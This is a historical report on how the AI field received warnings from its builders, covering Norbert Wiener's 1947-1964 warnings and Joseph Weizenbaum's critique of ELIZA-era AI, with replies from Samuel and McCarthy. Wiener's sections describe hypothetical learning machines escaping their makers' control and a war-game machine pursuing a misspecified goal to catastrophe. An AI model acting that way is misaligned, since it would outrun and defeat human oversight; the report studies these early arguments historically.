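# How the AI field has received warnings from its own builders, 1947 to 2026

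## Who counts as a builder, and what it means to heed a warning

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as understand language, learn, reason and solve problems. The name dates from 1955, when four researchers used it in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, points out that the mathematician Norbert Wiener was warning about such machines before anyone called them AI. Other scientists and engineers working on such machines have also given warnings since then, and their colleagues and employers have responded with anything from silence to a change of policy.

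In this report, a builder is someone who has made AI systems or the computing they rest on, or who holds a technical role in a project that depends on them. This includes a software engineer on a weapons programme who writes no AI code but knows whether the whole system can work. A warning is a public or internal statement that the work may cause serious harm or fail badly, whether or not it includes a request for a halt, a test or a law.

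A warning's framing is the kind of problem the builder describes, such as a technical fault, a moral limit, a labour question or a threat to human survival. The same machine can prompt warnings with different framings. For example, a builder might say that a program for sorting job applicants misreads short CVs, that no machine should judge a person, or that the program will put recruiters out of work. Engineers know how to respond to the first complaint, but they have no obvious way to repair a program that should not exist on moral grounds.

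Outside critics do not count as builders, however good their arguments, because they have not made the systems they criticise. This excludes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose attack Muehlhauser (2016) considers the most substantive of the early years, and the applied mathematician James Lighthill, who wrote a sceptical survey of the field for a British research council in 1973. Builders differ from such critics partly in what they know and partly in what they stand to lose. A builder who convinces colleagues to stop may be giving up a grant, a salary or a life's work, and is asking the colleagues to do the same, whereas a philosopher who convinced everyone that AI was hopeless would have lost little.

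### Who paid for the work

How much a builder stands to lose depends on who is paying. At first, the armed forces paid for most of the work. The US Army commissioned ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, in 1943 for its ballistics laboratory, and federal money later paid for most of the country's early digital computers, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing. The historian Thomas Haigh estimates that the military received about 80 per cent of all federal research and development money in the 1950s, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), a column in Communications of the ACM (Association for Computing Machinery). IBM earned more in the 1950s from custom military systems than from its new lines of standard computers.

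AI began on small sums. Despite its officers' doubts, the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, and companies paid for their own staff to attend. The Air Force paid for nearly all of the Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems in logic. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), two assistant professors started an AI project in 1957 after a military-funded laboratory promised them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. Business was less keen. An internal IBM report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, according to the National Research Council.

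The scale of funding changed in 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened a computing office. ARPA became the main source of American money for AI and remained so into the 1990s. Project MAC, an ARPA-funded computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives, and ARPA backed well-connected groups without formal competitive review. J.C.R. Licklider, the office's first director, had taught at MIT. He sent MIT a great deal of money, went back there to run Project MAC, and then returned to ARPA for a second term.

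Historians disagree about how defence money affected AI research. Haigh cites Paul Edwards, who argued that under ARPA's influence early AI became part of an impossible Cold War effort to seal the United States inside a technological shield. Haigh is inclined to see the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a small part of a huge defence budget into their private obsessions. On either reading, the field was vulnerable because it relied on a handful of sponsors, needed expensive computers and had almost nothing to sell. Its health depended on persuading those sponsors that a spectacular success was close. A builder who said publicly that it was not close put everyone's funding at risk, including that of people who privately agreed.

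With the Mansfield Amendment, which the National Research Council dates to 1969, Congress limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to the military. The main laboratories kept most of their money, but their funders now wanted interim reports and tangible results.

AI gained paying customers in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists. The best-known example, XCON, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers into manufacturing configurations. According to Haigh's later Communications of the ACM column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), the company boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied, and public funding grew because the US government feared that Japan would overtake the United States in computing. In 1983 DARPA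 announced its Strategic Computing Program, with $1 billion planned over ten years and some 60 per cent of the funds going to industry. Total federal spending on AI research, including that programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Builders who voiced doubts now risked disappointing investors and defence contractors as well as programme managers.

The expert-systems trade shrank at the end of the decade, and a different technique, machine learning, brought the large companies in. Machine-learning programs pick up patterns from data, and the strongest ones need a great deal of data and computing power. Universities still released most of the significant machine-learning models in 2014. By 2022, industry released 32 and academia three, according to Silicon Republic's *Industry has overtaken academia in AI dominance, report claims* (2023), which cites Stanford's annual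 AI Index. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 87 notable models from industry and one from academia. Researchers pick the models for that list by hand, so it is not a complete count, but a few doubtful entries could not account for a gap that large.

The sums involved have grown too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to spend as much as $828 billion in 2026 on capital projects, including data centres and chips. In the third quarter, four of the five spent more on such projects than their operations brought in. Those four have committed the money before the income arrives, so slowing down would be far more expensive for them than for a professor with a room and a keypunch.

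Company money has also changed who can check a warning. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025 without their training code, and several of the largest companies no longer disclose the size of their models or how long they trained them. To find out whether a frontier company (one that trains the most capable models of its time) is doing something dangerous, outsiders often have to rely on the people who work there.

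### Four outcomes

Four words describe what can happen to a warning.

| Outcome | Meaning | What the record has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Colleagues and employers gave no substantial reply that anyone can find | A search of the likely places that turns up nothing |
| Dismissed | They answered and rejected it, on the argument or on the person | A reply that says no |
| Absorbed | Part of it became accepted work or vocabulary, without the restraint it asked for | New research, terms or job titles, while the activity in question carried on |
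| Heeded | Someone took the action it asked for, at least for a time | A halt, a refusal or a new rule, with a date |

More than one of these can apply to the same warning. In an invented example, a programmer at a company that sells software for reading X-rays writes to management with two complaints. The program misses fractures in small children because it learned from images of adults, and hospitals are using its results to send patients home without a doctor looking at the image. The programmer asks the company to stop selling to children's hospitals until it fixes the fault, and to require a doctor's signature at every hospital.

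The company hires two people to study the software's errors with children. Within a year "paediatric error rate" is a standard line in its manuals, and other firms have copied it. But the company never stops selling to children's hospitals, so this half of the warning counts as absorbed. It would count as heeded if the company had suspended those sales for even four months. The chief executive responds to the other half by saying that tired doctors miss more fractures than the software does, and that the programmer is sentimental about doctors. This half counts as dismissed, because the first reply disputes the argument and the second criticises the programmer.

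The labels describe the response to a warning, not its merit. The chief executive may have been right about tired doctors. "Heeded" also does not establish the cause, since a company can drop a product because its engineers objected or because it was losing money, and will usually give the more flattering reason. "Ignored" is the least certain of the four labels because it rests on finding no record of a response, and informal conversations leave no record.

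### The questions and the choice of cases

Each case has to answer the same six questions.

- What did the builder claim would go wrong, and how soon?
- What did the builder ask for? Some asked for a ban, some for more research, some only for honesty about what the machines could do. A request for more research is much easier to grant than a ban.
- Who was the builder, and in what position? A professor with tenure and an employee with unvested shares run different risks.
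- Who would have borne the cost of heeding the warning? Often this was not the person who had to decide.
- What did colleagues and employers reply?
- What happened later, both to the builder and to the thing the builder warned about?

The nine cases run from 1947 to 2026. In each, a builder gave a warning that survives in documents, and someone responded in a way that a reader can still trace. Requiring a response excludes warnings that nobody answered, so "ignored" can describe only part of a case, such as an employer's silence while colleagues argued. Forgotten and mistaken warnings drop out of the record in much the same way.

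Most of the cases are American because most of the records are. Haigh observes in Communications of the ACM that the standard histories, at least those in English, present AI as almost entirely an Anglo-American project. They can mislead on basic points. In South Korea, for example, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, while the field was in a slump in the United States and Britain. The histories also lean towards a few famous laboratories, whose graduates gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. The National Research Council noted in 1999 that few of the histories drew on original papers, such as the files of researchers or funding agencies. A warning from a junior programmer in Seoul or Leningrad could have been as good as any of the nine, but it would be much harder to find.

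### The common account

People who work on the dangers of AI often say that the field dismissed early warnings from builders and others as science fiction until recently, when it no longer could.

A scholarly version appears in Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, where most thinking before 2000 about human-level AI and how to control it is "extremely speculative". As an example of how such ideas went down, the chapter quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who placed the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". Both expected machine intelligence to transform the world within decades, and Rees compared that belief to the Christian doctrine of the Rapture. (Rees later co-edited the book in which the chapter appears.)

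In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a researcher with ten years in the field recalls assuming that colleagues must have good reasons for not worrying about human extinction, and then concluding that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". *Diary of a Doomer*, also a first-hand account, says of the years after machine learning took off: "Most AI researchers just did not want to hear about it."

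This is decent evidence of a mood, but weaker evidence of how anyone replied to a particular warning, because memoirs by people who spent years losing an argument are unlikely to include their opponents' best answers. Calling an idea speculative also doesn't show how its first audience received it.

The field had a motive for avoiding talk of machines taking over. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, that AI had always been "on the border of respectability". Researchers in that position may well avoid the subject, whatever they think of the arguments.

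Still, people who checked other familiar stories about AI have found reasons to doubt them. One is the story of a supposed "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest after inflated expectations, in the mid-1970s. Haigh reports in *Communications of the ACM* that membership of the ACM's special interest group on AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Muehlhauser went back to a much-quoted 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which reported that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI at MIT, had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also misnamed Alan Turing as "Ronald".

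Some early facts also don't fit the common account well. The ACM adopted guidelines for professional conduct in 1966. In 1968 the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who did not build computers, asked how people could stay free in a computerised world. Müller writes that he was soon directing a Max Planck institute in Germany devoted to life in a scientific and technical world. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* reports that Wiener presented his worries about machines to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in late 1959 and published them as a paper early the next year. The association was a respectable platform, but speaking there does not show that anyone who built computers took his argument seriously.

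## Norbert Wiener on machines that outrun their makers, 1947 to 1964

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was a professor of mathematics at MIT. During the Second World War he worked on devices that predicted an aircraft's future position so that a gun could hit it. Cybernetics grew out of that work. *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006) describes cybernetics as the science of control and communication in the animal and the machine. Its main idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its own action, compares it with the target and corrects the difference. A thermostat does this, and so does a person reaching for a glass. According to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004), Wiener saw no essential difference between a person's intentional movement and a torpedo following a ship.

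In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) argued that a fast computer could act as the central nervous system of automatic machinery. It could take input from thermometers and photoelectric cells, and its output could drive motors. Wiener counts as a builder, although he wrote no AI programs, because engineers used his mathematics of prediction and control to make machines of this kind.

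### A refusal and an offer

Wiener's first public warning was a letter refusing to share a paper, which the *Atlantic Monthly* printed in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*. A research scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company had asked for a copy of the paper, which Wiener had written for a government defence committee during the war. Wiener (1947) replied that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki he no longer thought that giving out scientific information was necessarily innocent. He wrote that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect Americans. He promised to publish nothing more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

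Wiener also admitted that his refusal was largely a formality, since the company could get the paper from the government. He asked other scientists only to make their own decisions if they faced a similar request. In *Pure Science*, a column in the socialist paper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and reported that less moral but more logical critics had already attacked it successfully.

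On 13 August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the American car workers' union, to say that he had turned down an industrial corporation that asked him whether it should start making automatic control devices. His technical advice would have been to build a small, inexpensive, fast computer, connect it to instruments that sense what the machinery is doing, and feed the results back into the computer. He expected this to lead to a car assembly line without workers.

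In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, Wiener (1949) guessed that a crisis of unemployment would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war took workers away and factories rushed to replace them with machines. He saw that if he refused to sell the idea, somebody else would. He therefore suggested to Reuther that the union either make the machines itself and keep the profits for labour, or try to suppress the idea altogether. Wiener, who had approached the unions before and failed, offered to back either policy without pay.

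In the same year Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of the *New York Times*, asked Wiener for an article on the coming machine age. Markel was unhappy with the first draft and asked for another, but the paper never printed either. According to *Norbert Wiener*, a post on the website Monoskop (dusan, 2013), an independent scholar found the article in MIT's archives in December 2012. The article already contains the core of Wiener's later argument. Pessimists Archive quotes its prediction that machines will do what we ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do".

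### The argument of 1960

Wiener gave the full argument in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science on 27 December 1959, which *Science* published on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by urging readers to reject entirely the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. Many people had concluded from this belief that a machine must stay under human control and that people could interfere with it at any time.

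His counterexample was a program for playing checkers (draughts) at IBM. Arthur Samuel, who worked there, had written it. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, a short book of 1964, explains how a program of this type learns. It gives every legal move a score, which adds up several features of the resulting position after multiplying each by a weight:

score = (*a* × command of the board) + (*b* × freedom to move) + (*c* × number of pieces)

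The program then plays the move with the highest score. Wiener's examples of possible weights are 9, 4, 4 and 10, 3, 2. In an invented example, move A rates 4 for command, 2 for freedom and 3 for pieces, and move B rates 5, 1 and 1. A wins by 56 to 53 with the first set of weights, but B wins by 55 to 52 with the second. Between games the program uses its record to find the weights that best separate won positions from lost ones. It then uses those weights, which no person has chosen, in later games.

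Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could beat the people who had programmed them. He concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a board game. Samuel was no expert at checkers, his program was clumsy at finishing off an opponent, and he could have turned it off at any time. But the example did establish that a programmer can write every line of a program and still be unable to say what it will do, which Wiener needed for the next step of his argument.

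Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually. But he warned that a machine much faster than its operators may finish the job before they understand what it is doing, and then their criticism comes too late to matter. An off switch does not solve this, because the operators have to know when to use it. Wiener compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand up because they receive no signals about the position of their limbs.

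Wiener also warned that machines carry out instructions literally. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It keeps making bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner may be bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. His more serious case was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. Somebody would have to write the rules for winning those games, and if they left out something the country cares about, such as its own survival, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

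Wiener wrote that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The bottle factory is the weaker of the two examples. It illustrates a badly chosen goal but not the problem of speed, because an owner would have six months to walk through the warehouse and notice the bottles. The war machine illustrates both problems. It was also harder for readers to dismiss in 1960, since Wiener thought that simpler automatic devices that did not learn were probably already in use for the same purpose.

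Wiener asked for very little in the article. He wanted scientists to imagine where new techniques might lead and to stop assuming that faster was better. He proposed no ban, test or law. In *God and Golem* he was a little more specific. He would not ride in the first automatic car without a handle for taking over, and he wanted a human expert to check machine translations. No particular person or body could have accepted or rejected these requests. Wiener also thought that "failsafe" devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, were useful only against dangers that somebody had already recognised.

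### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" except when it malfunctions. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. In his view, anyone who thought otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

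Samuel's claim is almost word for word the belief Wiener had set out to reject four months earlier, and Samuel knew he was contradicting Wiener. Pessimists Archive quotes his sentence with the words "Wiener to the contrary" in the middle. The reply is odd because Samuel's own program was the best evidence against it.

Samuel and Wiener were partly using "put in" differently. Samuel meant that everything a program does can be traced to its instructions and data. That is true, and Wiener conceded in 1964 that it was true "in one sense". Wiener meant that the programmer need not have foreseen the result. If Samuel had foreseen all of his program's new habits, he should have beaten it easily, but for a considerable period he lost to it fairly consistently. Tracing a move to its causes afterwards would not have helped him during the game.

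Samuel's point about the will misses the main argument too. The bottle factory has no will, and the trouble is that it does exactly what its owner asked. His phrase "subsidiary intentions" describes the danger rather well, since a machine that derives its own intermediate steps from a badly stated goal will derive bad ones.

Still, Wiener's article gave Samuel some grounds for criticism. It compares intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, and warns that the "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer. The comparison suggests a machine with purposes of its own, which Wiener's examples of the factory and the war game don't require. Wiener had been more careful in an earlier paper, which Samuel dated to 1952. There he wrote that the dangers of machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from any independent will, a point on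 which he and Samuel then agreed.

Samuel probably believed what he wrote in his reply, although his employer, IBM, sold computers and had an obvious interest in a calm public. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for social scientists, Samuel (1962) again wrote that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He went on saying much the same, in harsher terms, even after he had left IBM for Stanford.

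Samuel's harsher terms come from drafts of March 1981, written after P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, asked him to comment on Wiener's 1952 paper. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised that paper as level-headed and contrasted it with the "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in Wiener's later work. He had used the same phrase in a draft saved the day before, where he added that events had shown the fears to be "largely unjustified". In other passages in the files, he wrote only of an "obsession". In the covering letter, he told Masani that it was hard to write a satisfactory review while disagreeing with Wiener so much. Samuel was prepared to send the words "almost paranoid" to a colleague, but the files do not show whether Masani published them.

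Samuel also gives Wiener some unintended support in one of the drafts. He thought Wiener had underestimated computers, which had become far better at handling information than Wiener expected. Samuel wrote that Wiener's obsession would have been greatly increased if he had foreseen this.

### How the press treated it

Pessimists Archive found that newspapers presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who had predicted that machines would rule over people. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said there was "definitely" a danger of computers getting the upper hand, which he attributed mainly to the intellectual laziness of people who did not know what machines could and could not do. Hong quotes a humorous 1961 poem by Felicia Lamport in which scientists fear that thinking machines will "make mincemeat of Wieners".

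Business journalists preferred Samuel's views to Wiener's. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long feature in *Fortune*, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice, one of the stories Wiener had used, but never mentioned Wiener. It spent several paragraphs on the views of Samuel, who said that the limits of the computer lay in man, and that people would stay on top because they would have to understand thinking better in order to program it. He allowed one apparent exception, which was that somebody might build a machine as complex as the brain and it might act independently. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

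Burck treated the argument about time more favorably in *Fortune*. He reported a warning by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, in *Science*, that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally in charge to exercise any judgment. He called their case one-sided but admitted it had a valid point, and wrote that military and computer experts were already studying the problem of speed.

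### The name of the field

One reason more AI researchers didn't answer Wiener may be that the field had cut itself off from him at the start. The evidence comes from John McCarthy, who helped write the Dartmouth proposal. In a draft book review, *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield* (1989), he recalled that one reason for inventing the term "artificial intelligence" was to escape association with cybernetics. He wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him.

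This does not show that McCarthy was avoiding Wiener's warnings. He doesn't mention them, and he chose the name in 1955, five years before the article in *Science*. His stated objection was that cybernetics concentrated on analog feedback, which uses continuous signals in circuits, while he and his colleagues came to think that programming digital computers was the way forward. Marvin Minsky told McCarthy that he had not been influenced by Wiener either, because he disagreed with Wiener's ideas. McCarthy was also recalling a decision more than thirty years old, and he described his objection to cybernetics as only "one of the reasons" for the name.

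His account does suggest that the people best placed to respond to the 1960 article said little about it because they had already decided that Wiener belonged to a different subject. The technical grounds for that decision look weaker now than they did in 1989. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook on the mathematics of machine learning, argues that the advances of the past decade are closer to Wiener's programme of the 1940s than to the one proposed at Dartmouth. That is a point about his science, and it doesn't show that his warnings were correct.

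### What became of each warning

The military warning changed Wiener's own conduct but had little other effect. Critics dismissed it, and the armed forces kept funding computing and control research through the 1960s, as Hong describes. Wiener does not seem to have suffered for it officially. He kept his professorship and received the National Medal of Science in 1963.

Wiener's warning about labour became a public argument. According to Hong, American manufacturing used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. They spread without the union control or the suppression that Wiener had offered to support, and the car workers' union did not go into making them. By 1963 Wiener thought that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural", while Burck assured *Fortune*'s readers that computers were helping the economy to keep growing. The disaster Wiener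 had expected within ten to twenty years did not happen, and in 1981 Samuel wrote that the automatic factory was still not fully realised.

During Wiener's lifetime, the main reply from a fellow builder on loss of control was Samuel's dismissal. Wiener died in March 1964, a year before the statistician I. J. Good published a different argument, about machines that design better machines. For decades, few technical readers took up Wiener's 1960 article. In 2004 Hong still treated it as a sign of how people in the 1960s had come to see humans and machines. Around the mid-2010s, Stuart Russell and other AI researchers began to quote its sentence about purpose as an early statement of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

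## Joseph Weizenbaum and the tasks computers should not be given, 1966 to 1976

Wiener feared that people would lose control of their machines. Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008), a computer scientist at MIT, thought that people should not give certain tasks to machines, even machines that they fully controlled and that did the tasks well. He had fled Nazi Germany with his parents in 1936 and written early banking software for General Electric before coming to MIT, according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*

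### ELIZA and its users

Weizenbaum published a description of his best-known program, ELIZA, in 1966. A person typed a sentence in ordinary English, and ELIZA searched it for keywords on a list. Each keyword had patterns for taking the sentence apart and templates for building a reply. For example, a simplified rule for "I am" could move the words that came next to the end of "How long have you been". ELIZA also swapped pronouns, so that "my" became "your". When it found no keyword, it replied with a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

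The Guardian (2023) reprinted part of the sample conversation with ELIZA that Weizenbaum published. The program had no representation of men, boyfriends or complaints. When a woman types that her boyfriend made her come here, ELIZA repeats the statement with the pronouns changed. When she complains that men are always bugging women, the word "always" alone triggers a request for a specific example.

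ELIZA's most famous version imitated a Rogerian therapist, who reflects patients' remarks back to them. This setting hid the program's lack of knowledge about the world. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, quotes Weizenbaum's explanation that a psychiatrist can ask to hear about the San Francisco fishing fleet without the patient wondering why such a clever man doesn't already know about it. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people and machines converse, including how people misinterpret what they read, and never meant to build a chatbot.

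Weizenbaum already knew that a simple program could look clever. In 1962 he had described a strategy for gomoku, a board game won by getting five pieces in a row, and remarked on its "wonderful illusion of spontaneity". But he expected such illusions to be fragile, and wrote in 1966 that once someone explains how a program works, "its magic crumbles away".

According to The New Republic, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary sat down to use ELIZA and soon asked him to leave the room so that she could have privacy. In the historian Zachary Loeb's milder version, she reacted as if Weizenbaum had interrupted a private conversation. The story comes from Weizenbaum, who repeated it for the rest of his life, so the details are uncertain. In both versions she knew she was typing to a program her boss had written.

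Weizenbaum was also bothered that some psychiatrists saw ELIZA as a step towards automated therapy. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who used computers to model neurosis and paranoia, worked in this area. Colby had helped Weizenbaum with the programming tools later used for ELIZA, and Weizenbaum thanked him in print in 1963 for "continuing and generous advice and support". By 1976 Weizenbaum was calling the idea behind Colby's work obscene.

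Loeb found evidence that Weizenbaum had doubts about his own field before ELIZA's users, in the usual account, turned him against it. At a 1965 symposium of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Weizenbaum called computers "potentially dangerous instruments" and told his colleagues to learn to say "I will not do this".

### The argument of *Computer Power and Human Reason*

Weizenbaum set out his case in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, published in 1976. Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, boiled its 280 pages down to three steps. In the reconstruction by Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, they are roughly these:

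1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that no language can describe.
3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Weizenbaum wrote in his book that he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He quoted the line in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) to correct a common reading of the second step, that computers could never be very intelligent. He argued that people learn what they know by growing up as human beings among other human beings, whereas a computer would learn from some other kind of experience. He concluded that its intelligence would always be alien to ours in a certain range of human affairs, however powerful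 it became.

Weizenbaum also made a more modest argument, which The New Republic quotes. Since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, people "ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". Unlike his argument from alienness, this one would lapse if someone built a wise computer.

His main example was psychotherapy. McCarthy had asked what could be wrong with a computer therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain disorders but does the patient terrible harm. He wrote that no one should lead patients to think of themselves as mere objects, and he feared that treatment by a computer would necessarily do this.

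The last step of Weizenbaum's argument, that patients come to see themselves as objects, is the weakest because he offered no observations of patients. The story about his secretary does little to support it, since she seems to have treated the machine as a person, which is a different mistake from treating herself as an object.

Weizenbaum applied the same standard to research. Buchanan reports that he wanted scientists to give up projects that amounted to an attack on life itself or put a machine in the place of respect, understanding and love between people, as well as projects with irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee. He also distrusted the speech-recognition research that ARPA was paying for. He thought its main sponsor saw it as a long step towards an automated battlefield, and that governments would use it to listen in on telephone calls. In his response to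 McCarthy he cited an August 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort through nearly all cable and telex traffic leaving the United States. He believed telephone calls had escaped only because computers could not yet recognise speech.

### The quarrel with McCarthy

John McCarthy, who had named AI, then ran Stanford's AI laboratory. In March 1976 he circulated a draft review over the ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded network that linked the main computing laboratories. He wrote that the book owed much of its rhetoric and political assumptions to the new left, the radical student and anti-war politics of the 1960s. He also warned outsiders that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT lay behind the book.

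Weizenbaum answered on 16 April. He wrote that "new left" was being used as "pinko" and "commie" had been not long before, and called the suggestion about MIT jobs "bizarre and absurd". He then went through McCarthy's list of the book's main points and accepted only one as his own, that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do. He denied ever telling researchers to give up on a problem because it had gone unsolved for twenty years, and quoted a passage in which he argued the opposite. He also made a political jab of his own by putting "Defense" in quotation marks whenever he named the Department of Defense.

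McCarthy (1976) replied two days later in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. He agreed to drop the sentence about the new left unless he could find a clearer way to put it, and to reword the remark about academic politics. He also admitted that Weizenbaum had caught a misstatement in his claim that science was the main source of knowledge. Weizenbaum had asked whether McCarthy relied on science to know who his father was. McCarthy changed the phrase to "the main reliable source of general knowledge", but added that he wasn't satisfied with that either.

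McCarthy would not change his position on the Defense Department. He said he had raised politics specifically to defend it, because he thought the country had suffered from scientists becoming estranged from defence. His laboratory, like the rest of the field, relied on ARPA's money and so stood to benefit from that view. But he offered to drop the subject if Weizenbaum would stop attacking the department.

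Despite the insults, neither man wanted work on a computer therapist to go ahead at that point. McCarthy wrote that he knew of none he would support, and that such work was premature until scientists understood mental processes better. They disagreed about what would make it acceptable. One question McCarthy proposed for debate was whether it would be immoral to try to write such a program if its makers took medicine's usual precautions in testing for benefits and side effects. Weizenbaum thought a program could pass those tests and still damage how people understood themselves.

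McCarthy also rejected the idea that computers must remain alien. His counterexample was people who are deaf and blind, who develop a view of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. The comparison is poor because they have human bodies and families, and most of what Weizenbaum meant by socialisation is open to them.

McCarthy made a much stronger point when he asked for a definition of "obscene" research, and how a poor graduate student in AI could be sure of not doing any. He argued that when people regard a line of research as obscene, they begin to ask how to prevent it, and that some were already making proposals. He named the activists of Science for the People, whom he called "thugs", and a wider movement for technology assessment that he thought wanted the power to approve scientific work. He feared that Weizenbaum was helping them.

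Buchanan quotes a passage from the book that makes this worry look reasonable. In it, Weizenbaum asked whether the duty to stop treating life as an object was a sufficient reason to halt research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and a reason "that does not even have to be spoken". Nobody can check an unspoken reason or say where it stops applying, so an official with power over grants could use it against almost anything.

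Weizenbaum could partly answer this objection, because he wanted individual scientists to refuse such work and proposed no board or law. He also wrote that people need no expert guidance on moral questions, so his principles needed no priesthood to interpret them. McCarthy accepted that Weizenbaum did not want to be the judge, but replied that a vague statement attracts would-be priests whenever a group attaches great importance to it. That is true whatever its author intended. The objection is weaker against Weizenbaum's ban on computer therapists, because he gave reasons for it that anyone could dispute.

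McCarthy ended by challenging Weizenbaum to a public debate, preferably at MIT. His proposed questions included whether the idea of obscenity can apply to research and whether ARPA's speech project was immoral. Surviving messages from September 1976 are about printing the reviews, with no mention of a debate. This suggests but doesn't prove that none took place.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum were still arguing ten years later, by then about missile defence as well. In *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) wrote that he placed no limit on how well computers might eventually understand people, and that Weizenbaum thought nobody would ever succeed. He compared the dispute to one about whether people will ever travel to other galaxies. He also seemed less worried about interference. People who consider AI unscientific "hardly ever attempt witch hunts", he wrote, although "unscientific" is a much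 milder charge than "obscene".

### Three calmer reviewers

Three other scientists who reviewed the book in 1976 also disliked its tone. Benjamin Kuipers of MIT's AI laboratory called its accusations "harsh and sometimes shrill", Buchanan complained of backbiting, and the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg objected to personal attacks built on twenty-year-old quotations. They had a point, since Weizenbaum (1975) had described a type he called the compulsive programmer, whose pathology involved fantasies of omnipotence. McCarthy asked him to name one or two, or at least to say how many worked in MIT's laboratories.

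But all three also addressed Weizenbaum's argument. Kuipers wrote a note, *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"* (1976), after a seminar with Weizenbaum and sent it to McCarthy. In it he accepted that an enormous cultural gulf would separate people from any intelligent computer. He thought a computer would therefore be unsuitable as a psychiatrist or a judge, since both need to share a good deal of culture with the people they deal with. Kuipers called this a technical judgment and not a moral one. He also insisted that a human being must be responsible for anything a machine does, at least until someone can say what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility.

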